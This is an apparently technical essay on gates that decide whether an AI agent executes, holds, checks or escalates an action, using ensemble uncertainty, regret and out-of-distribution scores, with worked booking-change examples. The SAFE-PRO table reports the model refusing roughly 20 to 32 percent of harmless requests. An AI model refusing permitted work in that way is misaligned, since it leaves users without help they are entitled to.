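*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) splits the variance before penalizing it. Its networks represent ignorance by a distribution over their weights and chance by an extra random input, so the total variance can be divided into an epistemic and an aleatoric part by the same law as for the ensemble. The paper then chooses a control policy by balancing expected cost against both kinds of risk, with a domain expert deciding how much each should count. Weighting the two risks separately makes more sense there than for a yes/no failure. The total variance of a yes/no outcome depends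 only on p, but a cost in money or time can vary a lot or a little around the same mean, and someone may reasonably dislike the variation itself.

### What could set k

The user chooses the weight in both of these methods. Kahn and colleagues accurately describe k as a way to trade safety against task completion, but that description doesn't help the user choose its value.

The value of k matters a great deal. Suppose an ensemble has 100 members, of which 97 predict a failure probability of 0 and three predict 1. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.171, so with k = 1 the score is 0.201 and the gate holds the action. If the ensemble's mean prediction is roughly right, executing 1,000 unrelated actions of this kind would lose about 300 in total, while holding them all would lose 2,000.

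One could read the penalized score as a cautious upper limit on the true odds θ. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by k or more standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). With k = 1, this only guarantees that θ reaches the score at most half the time. Lowering that bound to 5 percent takes a k of about 4.4, which would give action B a score of 1.42. Someone would still have to choose the 5 percent, and it isn't clear why a gate meant to minimize losses should act on an upper limit.

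### Unfamiliar actions

A better reason to add a term is that the failure predictor may have no basis for its estimate. Franc and colleagues use a second term for inputs from outside the training population, and they derive it from a cost model that applies directly to a gate.

Let π be the share of proposed actions that come from outside the training population. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of action x among familiar and unfamiliar actions, and let r(x) be the expected loss from executing x if it is familiar, which is 10p in the booking example. Holding a familiar action loses H. Executing an unfamiliar action loses Lᵤ on average, and holding one loses Hᵤ, which is smaller than Lᵤ. Weighted by how often an action like x arrives, the expected losses are:

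executing: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × r(x) + π × p_out(x) × Lᵤ

holding: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × H + π × p_out(x) × Hᵤ

The gate should hold x when the first line exceeds the second. Moving the unfamiliar terms to one side and dividing by (1 − π) × p_in(x) gives:

hold if r(x) + (Lᵤ − Hᵤ) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > H

The optimal score is the ordinary expected loss plus a constant times the likelihood ratio g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x), which measures how much more typical x is of unfamiliar actions than of familiar ones.

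Unlike k, this constant has a definite value once the designer states the losses and the share of unfamiliar actions. If 1 percent of actions are unfamiliar, and executing one loses 10 on average while holding one loses 2, the constant is (10 − 2) × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.08. A change with a failure probability of 0.10 has an r(x) of 1, so the gate holds it once g(x) exceeds about 12.4. If 5 percent of actions are unfamiliar, that limit drops to about 2.4.

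An action at the first of these limits, with a g(x) of 12.4, has an 11 percent chance of being unfamiliar. Executing it loses 10 if it is unfamiliar and 1 otherwise, for an average loss of 2, the same as holding it. The extra term is therefore part of the expected loss, and adding it does not count any loss twice.

A designer who can't quantify the losses can set limits instead. For example, the designer might require the gate to accept at least 70 percent of familiar inputs and at most 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, with as few errors as possible among the familiar inputs it accepts. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score still has the form r(x) plus a constant times g(x), with the constant determined by the limits.

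*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form from a limit on the share of inputs that the classifier may reject. Chow's rule is the special case in which accepting an unfamiliar input carries no penalty. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier has learned ten classes, an eleventh appears only after training, and the ten known classes are equally likely for every input. The classifier's confidence is then always 10 percent, whether the chance of the new class is 1 percent or 99 percent, so no threshold on confidence can separate the two cases.

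Franc and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an artificial problem in which every distribution is known exactly. Each input is a single number. Three familiar classes follow bell curves centered on −1, 1 and 3, and a quarter of all inputs are unfamiliar and cluster tightly around 3. Every gate uses the same optimal classifier and must accept at least 70 percent of the familiar inputs. The table gives the error rate among the familiar inputs that each gate accepts, under two alternative limits on the unfamiliar ones.

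| Score used by the gate | At most 20% of unfamiliar inputs accepted | At least 90% of accepted inputs familiar |
|---|---|---|
| r(x) only | cannot meet the limit | cannot meet the limit |
| g(x) only | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| r(x) + 0.2 × g(x) | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| r(x) + tuned constant × g(x) | 13.3% | 12.9% |

The gate that uses r(x) alone fails because the unfamiliar inputs lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's predicted error rate is only about 9 percent. The gate that uses g(x) alone avoids those inputs but doesn't account for the overlap between the familiar classes. The tuned score had to do at least as well as the others because each is a special case of it. The table therefore shows how much a second score can help when both are exact, whereas a real gate has to estimate them.

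The gain from combining scores nearly disappears when the scores are estimated. Franc and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs from other collections as unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar collection, the error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.676 percent using confidence alone and 0.665 percent using KNN, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images. Combining the two gave 0.652 percent, about one fewer error per 7,700 accepted images than KNN alone. Combining confidence with a different detector, VIM, gave 0.676 percent, the same as confidence alone. Several of the results are ties, although Franc and colleagues describe the combined scores as consistently better. The test was also easy for single scores, because the limit on unfamiliar images was loose enough for every method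 to meet.

The theorem supports a penalty for unfamiliarity, and disagreement between ensemble members is only a proxy for that. Members trained on the same data can agree about an action unlike anything in that data, and they can disagree about a familiar one that is hard to learn. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, but the likelihood ratio does not. The agent may have already encountered a thousand fields with undocumented formats, in which case action B is familiar, g(x) is low and this theorem gives no reason to hold the change.

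### Limits on both risk and regret

Paplhám and colleagues start from a different goal, and their result does distinguish the two booking changes. Their system can reject cases, and it should accept as many as possible while keeping two averages within set limits among those it accepts. These are the loss (selective risk) and the regret (how much the loss exceeds that of the best choice under the true odds).

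For each case x, let a(x) be the expected loss of the best choice under the true odds, and let e(x) be the regret of the choice that the system actually makes. These are the aleatoric and epistemic parts, and they add up to the expected loss of the system's choice. The theorem says that every optimal rule has the form:

accept if (1 − w) × a(x) + w × e(x) ≤ threshold

The weight w lies between 1/2 and 1. At w = 1/2 both parts count equally, so the score is half the expected loss and the rule is Chow's. At w = 1 only the regret counts, so the system accepts even a case that is very likely to go wrong, as long as no better choice was possible.

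The proof begins by replacing averages with totals. Suppose an optimal rule accepts a share c of all cases. Its total loss and total regret, per case proposed, are then at most c times the two limits. No other rule can accept more cases within the same totals. If one did, its averages would be below the limits, so the first rule would not be optimal.

Coverage, total loss and total regret all depend linearly on the probability of accepting each case. A standard result on constrained optimization (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) then says that the two limits can be replaced by two prices, u per unit of loss and v per unit of regret, neither of them negative. Accepting case x earns 1 for coverage and costs u × (a(x) + e(x)) + v × e(x). The rule should accept when the cost is below 1:

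u × a(x) + (u + v) × e(x) < 1

Dividing both sides by 2u + v makes the weights add up to 1, with the epistemic part weighted by w = (u + v)/(2u + v). Since u and v can't be negative, w is between 1/2 and 1. Regret is part of the loss, so the limit on risk counts both parts and the limit on regret counts the epistemic part again. The epistemic part therefore never gets less weight than the aleatoric part. If neither limit has an effect, u and v are both zero and the rule accepts everything.

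The same score can be written as a penalty. Dividing it by 1 − w gives:

expected loss + (v/u) × regret

This has the same form as the robotics score, with regret in place of the standard deviation and v/u in place of k. If the designer sets no limit on regret, or one too loose to have an effect, v is zero and the result is Chow's rule.

### The two booking changes

The theorem applies if we treat the ensemble as the agent's beliefs about the true odds. The agent chooses between executing and holding, with the same losses of 10 and 2 as before, and its reject option is to escalate to a person. The agent would execute either change, with an expected loss of 1.0.

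For action A, someone who knew the odds would also execute and also expect to lose 1.0, so the regret is 0. For action B, knowing the odds means knowing whether the date format is right. Executing is the best choice if the format is right, which has probability 0.9, but if it is wrong, the agent loses 10 where holding would have lost 2, a regret of 8. The expected regret is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 of the expected loss is the aleatoric part, the 0.1 × 2 that the agent would still lose by holding when the format is wrong.

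| | Expected loss | Aleatoric part | Expected regret | Score at w = 1/2 | Score at w = 2/3 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Action B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two actions tie at w = 1/2. At any higher weight B has the higher score, so the gate escalates it first.

Suppose the agent proposes 500 changes like A and 500 like B. If the gate lets them all through, the average loss is 1.0 and the average regret is 0.4. If the designer limits the average regret to 0.2, the gate can let through all 500 A changes but only 166 B changes, and it escalates the other 334. The average loss among the changes it lets through is still 1.0. The gate has to pick the 166 at random because all the B changes have the same score. The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, which excludes such ties, but Paplhám and colleagues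 note that when ties occur, an optimal rule may accept a random fraction of the tied cases.

Escalating 334 changes does not reduce the average loss on the rest, so any gain depends on what the person reviewing them does. If the person can look up the date format, the expected loss on a B change drops from 1.0 to 0.2, plus the value of the person's time. Looking into an A change only confirms that the odds are one in ten. Expected regret therefore equals the value of learning the true odds. If each review takes time worth 0.5, the firm minimizes expected loss by escalating every B change and no A change. If the person knows no more about the format than the ensemble does, the gain disappears.

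### From true regret to an ensemble's estimate

The theorem concerns the true a(x) and e(x), which a gate can't observe. Researchers can approximate them only where many people have judged the same case. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets that Paplhám and colleagues use, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images, and the spread of those labels approximates the true odds. A database change happens once and either fails or doesn't, so there is no similar spread from which to estimate its odds of failure.

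An ensemble can underestimate regret when its members share the same error. Suppose all ten members give a change a failure probability of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.90. The agent expects to lose 0.5 by executing the change and 2 by holding it, so it executes. At the true probability, executing loses 9 on average, so the true regret is 7. The estimated regret is 0 because the members agree, and no choice of w or k can correct this, since both multiply zero. Even where the two parts differ, weighting the estimated parts gained little in a benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues.

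Accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate split of the uncertainty either. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) examines the type of network that Depeweg and colleagues used. When trained with a common approximate method, the network reconstructed its training data well but divided the uncertainty wrongly, compared with a slower and more exact method. Depeweg and colleagues had noticed a similar sensitivity in their own training method, which gave a split close to that of the more exact method at one setting but not at others.

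Replacing regret with the variance of the members' estimates causes a further problem, because the two are equal only for squared error. The regret of stating p is the (p − θ)² term of the expected Brier score, and its average over the ensemble is the variance. A gate that executes or holds has different losses. Its disagreement matters only when some members' estimates lie below the threshold of 0.2 and others above it:

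| Members' estimates | Mean p | Variance | Agent's choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half say 0.05, half say 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.04 | hold | 0.75 |
| half say 0.50, half say 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.04 | hold | 0 |

In the first row, if the optimistic half is right, holding loses 2 and executing would have lost 0.5, so holding has a regret of 1.5 with probability one half. In the second row, holding is better whichever half is right. A penalty based on the variance is the same for both rows.

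Adding the standard deviation can raise the score when one member lowers its estimate of the failure probability. If all ten members give a change a failure probability of 0.19, its score with k = 1 is 0.19 and the gate executes it. If one member's estimate drops to 0, the mean falls to 0.171 but the standard deviation rises to 0.057, so the score becomes 0.228 and the gate holds the change. Executing is still the better choice under all ten estimates, so the expected regret is zero.

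A designer who wants the theorem's score should therefore compute expected regret from the gate's own losses, which takes only a few lines of code once the members' estimates are available. Finding the weight w is harder, because the designer can use data to find which w satisfies given limits on risk and regret, but not to decide what the limits should be. Those limits reflect how much worse the designer considers an avoidable loss than an unavoidable one of the same size.

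The designer can measure the weight, though, if they know what escalation achieves. Suppose a reviewer costs a fixed amount per case, always learns the true odds, and prevents a share s of the loss that would remain once the odds are known. Escalating is worthwhile when s × a(x) + e(x) exceeds that cost, which is the theorem's rule with w = 1/(1 + s). For a reviewer who looks up the date format but can't prevent write collisions, s = 0 and w = 1. For a reviewer who removes both kinds of loss, s = 1 and w = 1/2, so the failure probability is enough to rank the two changes.

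## The view that a weighted or trained formula should combine all signals

The score for learning robots and the rule that limits regret each combine two quantities. Many engineers would rather put every available signal into one formula, and the simplest such formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p + w₂ × (1 − c) + w₃ × v

Here p is the failure probability, c is the confidence and v is the variance of the ensemble members' estimates. The weights add up to 1, and the gate executes the action if the score is below a threshold. A designer can choose the weights by hand or fit them to recorded failures. Only fitting uses evidence about which actions fail, so the two approaches need separate arguments.

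### Weights chosen by hand

The main argument for choosing the weights by hand is that a new system has no record of failures to fit them to. Anyone can also check the arithmetic. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a booking change has a failure probability of 0.10, a confidence of 0.60 and a variance of 0.09. Confidence is subtracted from 1 before weighting, so the terms are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.018. The score is 0.188, and a reviewer can see that low confidence accounts for most of it. If the rental firm decides that the gate reacts too strongly to confidence, it can lower that weight without retraining anything.

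The weights also set how much a change in one signal counts relative to a change in another. In this example, a fall of 10 percentage points in confidence counts as much as a rise of 6 points in the failure probability. The method includes no way to check whether that ratio is right.

If 1 − c, where c is the confidence, repeats the failure probability p, and v is the total variance, a gate that weights all three equally ranks actions exactly as p does, and only the threshold changes. The formula can improve on p only if confidence carries separate information or v measures disagreement.

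### Three formulas from 2026

Three recent papers use sums with hand-set weights, but their inputs are quite different. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a gate for AI planners that reconfigure mobile networks, for example by putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFE-PRO, which makes a model that reads images and text stop and ask the user a question when its reasoning looks both uncertain and dangerous. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) scores language models' diagnoses of Wi-Fi failures from recorded network traffic.

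| Gate | Inputs and weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless network changes (energy saving) | 0.3 risk class of the action, 0.3 age of the planner's data, 0.2 conflict with other changes, 0.2 load on the resources | at most 0.30: may execute; 0.80 or more: reject; otherwise get more evidence |
| SAFE-PRO | 0.5 entropy, 0.5 predicted risk of an unsafe answer | 0.65 or more: ask the user |
| Wi-Fi diagnoses | 0.40 validity of the cited evidence, 0.30 stability across runs, 0.30 agreement with a second model | 0.70 or more: accept; otherwise send to a person |

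None of these scores is the three-term sum above. SAFE-PRO comes closest, since it includes a failure probability and a measure of low confidence. Two of the three terms in the Wi-Fi score measure agreement, so the score is high when the diagnosis looks reliable. The wireless score contains no probability, confidence or variance.

In the wireless score, putting a cell to sleep counts as a medium-risk action and adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With fresh data, no conflicts and resources at half load, the total is 0.25, and the executor can go ahead if the action passes its other checks. If the planner's data are 15 seconds old, half the permitted age, the score rises to 0.40 and the executor has to get more evidence first. A low-risk action can score at most 0.76, so in the energy-saving setting the score alone is never enough to reject one.

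Liu and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by replaying recorded requests with randomly drawn weights and varied thresholds. The executor wrongly let through a median of 0.7 percent of requests, with a 95th percentile of 2.4 percent. The score alone settles few cases, however. The executor fetched more evidence on 81 percent of attempts in the final test, and an action with a low score must still pass fixed checks and a statistical limit on its risk. The test therefore suggests that the weights matter little in this design, but it doesn't show that they are good weights. In the energy-saving simulation, a simpler rule that compared the current load with a margin for the action's risk class saved more energy on the paper's index than the whole executor, 3.86 against 3.15, with nearly the same rate of unsafe actions.

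The SAFE-PRO experiments give better evidence for combining signals. In one test case, a photograph of bleach and an acid-based toilet cleaner comes with a request to follow the label instructions. The model has to find out whether the user plans to mix the two, which would release chlorine gas. SAFE-PRO's risk term comes from a small network that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the current reasoning step leads to an unsafe answer. The table compares the full score with versions that use only one signal. Question counts are averaged over dialogues that reached a safe, complete answer, and the refusals come from a separate benchmark of harmless requests.

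| Signals in the score | Unsafe answers to users with unsafe intent | Questions per dialogue | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15.83% | 0.62 | 19.70% |
| Predicted risk only | 21.45% | 0.48 | 24.32% |
| Entropy only | 30.82% | 2.05 | 31.85% |

Entropy alone did badly because entropy can be high when a model is choosing between two equally safe phrasings. It led to more than three times as many questions as the full score and twice as many unsafe answers. The full score's advantage over predicted risk alone is harder to interpret. The risk-only version also led to fewer questions, so the 0.65 threshold may have been too high for it, and a lower one might have reduced the difference. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the full score cannot trigger a question for a dangerous step with almost no entropy, because such a step scores at most 0.5.

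The Wi-Fi score did not work as a gate. Henry and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each recording, asked Llama 3.3 70B for a second opinion, and had Claude Opus 4.1 write the final diagnosis after checking the candidates against the recorded packets. The scores for 103 cases ranged from 0.075 to 0.625. The threshold was 0.70, so the gate would have sent every case to a person, although Henry and colleagues counted 96 percent of the final diagnoses as correct. The scores were low mostly because of the evidence term, which multiplies the share of cited packets that exist by the share of evidence items that the model marks as supporting its verdict. The models often failed to mark those items.

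The paper also gives two versions of the formula that don't match. The first uses the weights in the table. The second, once multiplied out, gives 0.30 to evidence, 0.45 to stability and 0.25 to agreement. A diagnosis with perfect evidence, a stability of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.6 scores 0.70 under the first version and 0.63 under the second, so it would pass only under the first. A reader can find this kind of error in a hand-set sum, which supports the claim that such formulas are easy to audit.

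Better weights would probably not have fixed the score, because it barely separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the diagnoses that the ensemble chose by majority vote, a quarter of which counted as errors in the paper's calibration test. It was 0.41 for the final diagnosis, but this means very little because there were only four errors in 100 cases. The majority vote did even worse when judged on the verdict alone. All 104 cases in the study involved a real failure, but the vote was "no issue" or "insufficient evidence" in half of them. Runs that agreed strongly often shared the same wrong verdict. Henry and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how difficult a recording is, for example because it breaks off halfway, rather than whether the diagnosis is correct. They would still send low-scoring cases to people, as useful examples for improving later models.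 The final diagnosis's 96 percent accuracy may be an overestimate, since Sonnet and Opus helped write the reference answers.

Discovering this took about a hundred labeled cases. A sum with hand-set weights can run without failure data, but nobody can tell whether it works without that data.

### The scale problem

Variance also poses a problem in a weighted sum because it is on a different scale from the other two signals. The variance of the members' estimates is one of the two parts of the total variance p(1 − p), so it cannot exceed that total. When failures are unlikely, the variance must be small however much the members disagree.

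Suppose 19 of 20 ensemble members give an action a failure probability of 0 and one gives it 1. Then p is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475, the highest it can be. With a confidence of 0.95 and equal weights, the score is:

(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0475) / 3 = 0.049

A second action has a failure probability of 0.10, a confidence of 0.90 and no disagreement at all:

(0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.067

The action with the greatest possible disagreement among members gets the lower score. With equal weights and 1 − c equal to p, disagreement can raise the score by at most half. Variance would need more than 51 percent of the total weight to reverse the order here. Equal weights therefore make variance the least important signal, even if the designer chose them to treat the signals equally.

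Using the standard deviation, as the robotics researchers did, corrects this but can give disagreement too much weight. The first action's standard deviation is 0.218, which raises its score to 0.106, above 0.067. But suppose 99 of 100 members give another action a failure probability of 0 and one gives it 1. Its average failure probability is 0.01, but its standard deviation is almost 0.10, so with a confidence of 0.99 it scores 0.040. An action that all members rate at 0.05 scores 0.033. The gate would treat the action with the split ratings as riskier, although its expected loss is a fifth as large.

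A designer can avoid the question of units by replacing each signal with its rank among past actions, so that 0.9 means "higher than 90 percent of them". This makes the signals comparable but discards their size. If nearly all actions are harmless, one with a failure probability of 0.002 can have a rank of 0.9. An action's rank also changes when the mix of actions changes.

SAFE-PRO rescales its entropy term so that the 5th percentile of the values on a separate set of cases becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Values below that range are set to 0 and values above it to 1. This preserves relative distances within the range, but the most uncertain 5% of cases all get the same value. If failures are rare, many of them could be in that 5%.

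The log-odds of a probability, log(p/(1 − p)), suit rare failures better than the raw probability because they reflect ratios between small probabilities. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 is about as large a step in log-odds as going from 0.01 to 0.1, but only a tenth as large in raw probability. If two signals rest on separate evidence, Bayes' theorem also gives a simple way to combine them, which is to add their log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the overall failure rate. Suppose 2 percent of all actions fail and two signals each give a particular action a 10 percent chance of failure. The combined odds are (1/9 × 1/9) / (1/49), or about 0.60, which is a probability of 38 percent.

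But if the second signal only repeats the first, the right answer is still 10 percent. The designer has to know how much the signals overlap and can't learn this by rescaling them.

Disagreement is also hard to measure in log-odds, because an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. If the designer limits the estimates for action B to between 0.01 and 0.99, their standard deviation in log-odds is about 2.8. Widening the limits to 0.001 and 0.999, an equally arbitrary choice, barely changes the probabilities but raises the standard deviation by almost half, to about 4.1.

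### Fitting the weights to recorded failures

Logistic regression estimates the overlap from past outcomes. In this setting, it models the log-odds of failure as a weighted sum of the signals:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × (log-odds of p) + b₂ × (log-odds of 1 − c) + b₃ × s

where s is the standard deviation of the members' estimates. The fitting works as follows:

1. The developer logs the signals for each action before it runs, and afterwards sets Y to 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not.
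2. The fitting program starts with every coefficient at zero, so its estimate q is 0.5 for every action.
3. It calculates the loss, which is −log q for each failure and −log(1 − q) for each success.
4. For each coefficient, it averages (q − Y) × input over all the actions. A positive average means that lowering the coefficient would reduce the loss, and a negative one that raising it would. The program makes a small change and repeats the calculation until all the averages are zero.

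The input for b₀ is always 1, so when the program stops, the average q equals the observed failure rate.

This procedure accounts for overlap between signals without requiring anyone to specify it. If confidence merely repeats a calibrated failure probability, the two inputs are identical, so the loss depends only on the sum of b₁ and b₂, and the best sum is 1. When both signals indicate a 10 percent chance of failure, the model then estimates 10 percent. If the signals rest on separate evidence, the best value for each coefficient is 1, with b₀ correcting for the overall failure rate, and the estimate rises to 38 percent. With partial overlap, the estimate typically lies between the two.

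The fit also uses logged outcomes to set the weight on disagreement. Suppose the log contains 1,000 actions like A, with a mean estimate of 0.10 and no disagreement, and 80 of them failed. It also contains 500 like B, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, and 125 of those failed. The difference in log-odds between 8 percent and 25 percent is 1.34, so b₃ is 1.34/0.3, or about 4.5. The gate would then estimate a 25 percent failure probability for the next action like B and hold it, because executing would lose 2.5 on average and holding loses 2. If only 40 of the 500 had failed, both failure rates would be 8 percent and b₃ would be zero.

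Someone who thinks a calibrated failure probability is enough has no reason to object to a trained formula. Its output is still a failure probability, and disagreement affects that output only to the extent that disagreement has predicted past failures, so nothing is counted twice.

A weighted sum of log-odds cannot represent a signal that raises the risk in one situation and lowers it in another unless the developer adds a term combining the signal with the situation. Decision trees and neural networks can learn such patterns without an added term, but they generally need more examples of failures.

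A well-run system has too few failures to estimate a formula's weights precisely. Suppose a firm has logged 10,000 actions, of which one in 1,000, or ten, failed. Five failures occurred among the 2,000 actions with high disagreement and five among the other 8,000, so high disagreement seems to multiply the odds of failure by four. The variance of the log of that ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the two failure counts, so the log's standard error is √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63. Even for this single signal, the 95 percent interval for the true multiple runs from about 1.2 to 14, and another 10,000 successes would hardly narrow it.

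When failures are few and signals overlap, fitting can also produce absurd coefficients, such as 3 for one signal and −2 for another, so that a worse reading on the second lowers the estimated risk. Liu and colleagues, who fitted a logistic model alongside their hand-set score, prevented this by not allowing negative coefficients, so older data or more conflicts can never make an action look safer. They used separate simulated runs for fitting the candidate models, choosing between them and calibrating the result. They chose the simplest model whose loss was within one standard error of the best, which was a weighted sum with no combination terms. Because they used a simulator, they could also label proposals that the gate would have held, which a developer with only real logs can't do.

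### A trained gate for scientific results

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, dealt with the shortage of failures by creating them. They built two automated scientific workflows, one that compares methods for analyzing genetic data and one that simulates an epidemic, and injected faults such as wrong values and outdated inputs. Each workflow produces two results, and a gate decides whether to release each one. The researchers set a loss of 30 for any result that ends without a valid release, and added 150 if an invalid result is released. Releasing a result with failure probability p therefore loses 180p on average and withholding it loses 30, so the gate can release the result only when p is below one in six.

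A logistic regression estimates p from up to 18 inputs about the result itself, such as how close its numerical error came to the tolerance and how many problems remain unresolved. A second version adds nine inputs about the upstream steps the result depends on. In the training data, nine of the 27 inputs never varied, so the second version effectively used 18. The researchers fitted both versions on 2,000 records, 636 of them invalid. Those records came from only 33 groups of related cases, so they contain much less independent information than 2,000 unrelated records would.

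Before fitting anything, Acharya and colleagues set conditions for calling the output a probability. They required at least 20 records for fitting and 30 for calibration, with at least five of each outcome in the calibration records. On those records, the ECE had to be at most 0.10 and the Brier score had to beat that of a constant estimate equal to the overall failure rate. Researchers rarely set such conditions in advance, but these are lenient. Twenty records are too few to fit a model with even a dozen inputs. The constant estimate would itself pass the ECE test, and it would fail the Brier test only because its score would equal the one it had to beat.

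Both versions passed comfortably, with ECEs of 0.020 and 0.011. Their Brier scores were 0.190 and 0.184, against 0.219 for the constant estimate. They ranked results only modestly well, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.65 among results that the gate could still release. The estimates were therefore well calibrated on average but not very informative. They also reflect the researchers' own mixture of faults, in which almost a third of the records were invalid, and would be too high wherever faults are rarer.

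In a test on 60 new cases, with 120 results in total, the gate could run extra checks before deciding. The table compares it with simpler policies. After seeing the first results, Acharya and colleagues added the policies that check everything or check at random.

| Policy | Extra checks | Invalid results released | Valid results delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, which triggered no extra checks | 0 | 37 | 83 |
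| Check every result | 359 | 0 | 112 |
| Check at random | 251 | 3 | 101 |
| Trained estimate, own inputs only | 235 | 0 | 51 |
| Trained estimate, with upstream inputs | 248 | 0 | 100 |

Compared with checking everything, the estimate with upstream inputs needed 31 percent fewer checks and still let no invalid results through, but it also let through 12 fewer valid ones. Almost the same number of random checks let through only three invalid results, and 60 cases are too few to confirm that difference. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown the trained estimate to be better than chance at choosing what to check.

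The two trained estimates had almost the same AUROC, but in the genetics workflow the gate delivered 2 of 60 valid results using the version without upstream inputs and 51 using the version with them. At steps where no extra check was available, the estimate without upstream inputs stayed above one in six, so the gate withheld even sound results. A small change in the estimates can have a large effect if it moves many of them across the threshold.

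Extra checks improved the estimates far more than the choice of inputs did. The version with upstream inputs had a Brier score of 0.0036 at the last decision on each result, usually after a check, compared with 0.085 for a constant estimate. The researchers designed the checks to catch the faults they injected, so real checks would probably help less.

Even an accurate failure probability doesn't determine what to do about a result that is probably wrong. Acharya and colleagues therefore estimate two more numbers for each possible repair: f, the chance that it fixes an invalid result, and b, the chance that it spoils a valid one. After the repair, the failure probability is:

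p′ = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a result has a failure probability of 0.40. The expected loss is 72 if the gate releases it and 30 if the gate withholds it. Recomputing adds a loss of 3 and never spoils a valid result. If the fault came from an outdated input, recomputing might fix it 90 percent of the time, which would lower the failure probability to 0.04 and the total expected loss to 10.2. If the method itself is wrong, recomputing might fix it 10 percent of the time. The failure probability would still be 0.36, so the gate would withhold the result anyway, for a total loss of 33. The gate should therefore recompute in the first case and withhold without recomputing in the second, although the initial failure probability is the same.

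Neither a better fit nor more data would change this, because f and b describe the repair and the signals describe the risk.

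## The view that the signals should stay separate

Some designers object to any merged score, even a well-fitted one. They keep the signals separate and give each its own limit or response. They argue that different kinds of doubt call for different responses, and that adding the signals together lets a good value on one offset a bad value on another.

### Choosing between acting and checking

Suppose that before deciding on a booking change, the gate can run a check that reveals the true odds of failure. The check adds a loss of 0.3. As before, a failed change adds a loss of 10 and a held one adds a loss of 2.

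Checking action B first has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 = 0.5, instead of 1.0 for executing immediately, because the agent holds the change if the check shows that the date format is wrong. For action A, the check never changes the decision, so it raises the expected loss to 1.3. The gate should therefore check B and execute A, but no threshold on the failure probability can separate them because it is 0.10 for both.

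The check is worth running on B if it costs less than the expected regret of 0.8. This expected regret is also called the expected value of perfect information. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) note in *Act or Clarify?* that Raiffa and Schlaifer used it in 1961 to decide whether an experiment is worth its cost.

A penalty for disagreement doesn't solve the problem. With the standard deviation as the penalty and k = 1, action B scores 0.40. So does an action C to which all ten ensemble members give a failure probability of 0.40, but C needs a different response:

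| | Score with k = 1 | Cost of executing | Cost of holding | Cost of checking first | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | execute |
| Action B | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | check |
| Action C | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | hold |

Changing k only changes which action ties with B. For any k up to 3, some action on which all the members agree has the same score as B, and according to the ensemble's predictions, checking that action would reveal nothing.

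Someone who favors a single failure probability can accept all of this, because the gate still chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. But to find that option, the gate must also estimate what the check can reveal. If the documentation states the date format only half the time, the expected loss from checking B is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.9, only slightly lower than the expected loss from executing.

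People seem to follow a cruder version of this rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 120 participants to imagine instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a clarifying question. The ratings rose by about 20 points when a second option made the instruction ambiguous, but a third option had no further effect. They rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

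### Asking the user or looking it up

The right check depends on who or what has the missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system called PROUR that makes this choice for customer-service agents. A language model proposes several readings of what the user wants and, for each reading, estimates a probability for every candidate next action. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

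entropy of the averaged probabilities = disagreement between readings + average entropy within a reading

Suppose a customer wants to return the car "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates, and the agent knows how to enter both. The two possible writes are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between readings. Suppose instead that the date is clear but the agent is unsure which of two formats to use, with each equally likely. The entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from uncertainty within each reading. Asking the customer would help with the ambiguous date but not with the format.

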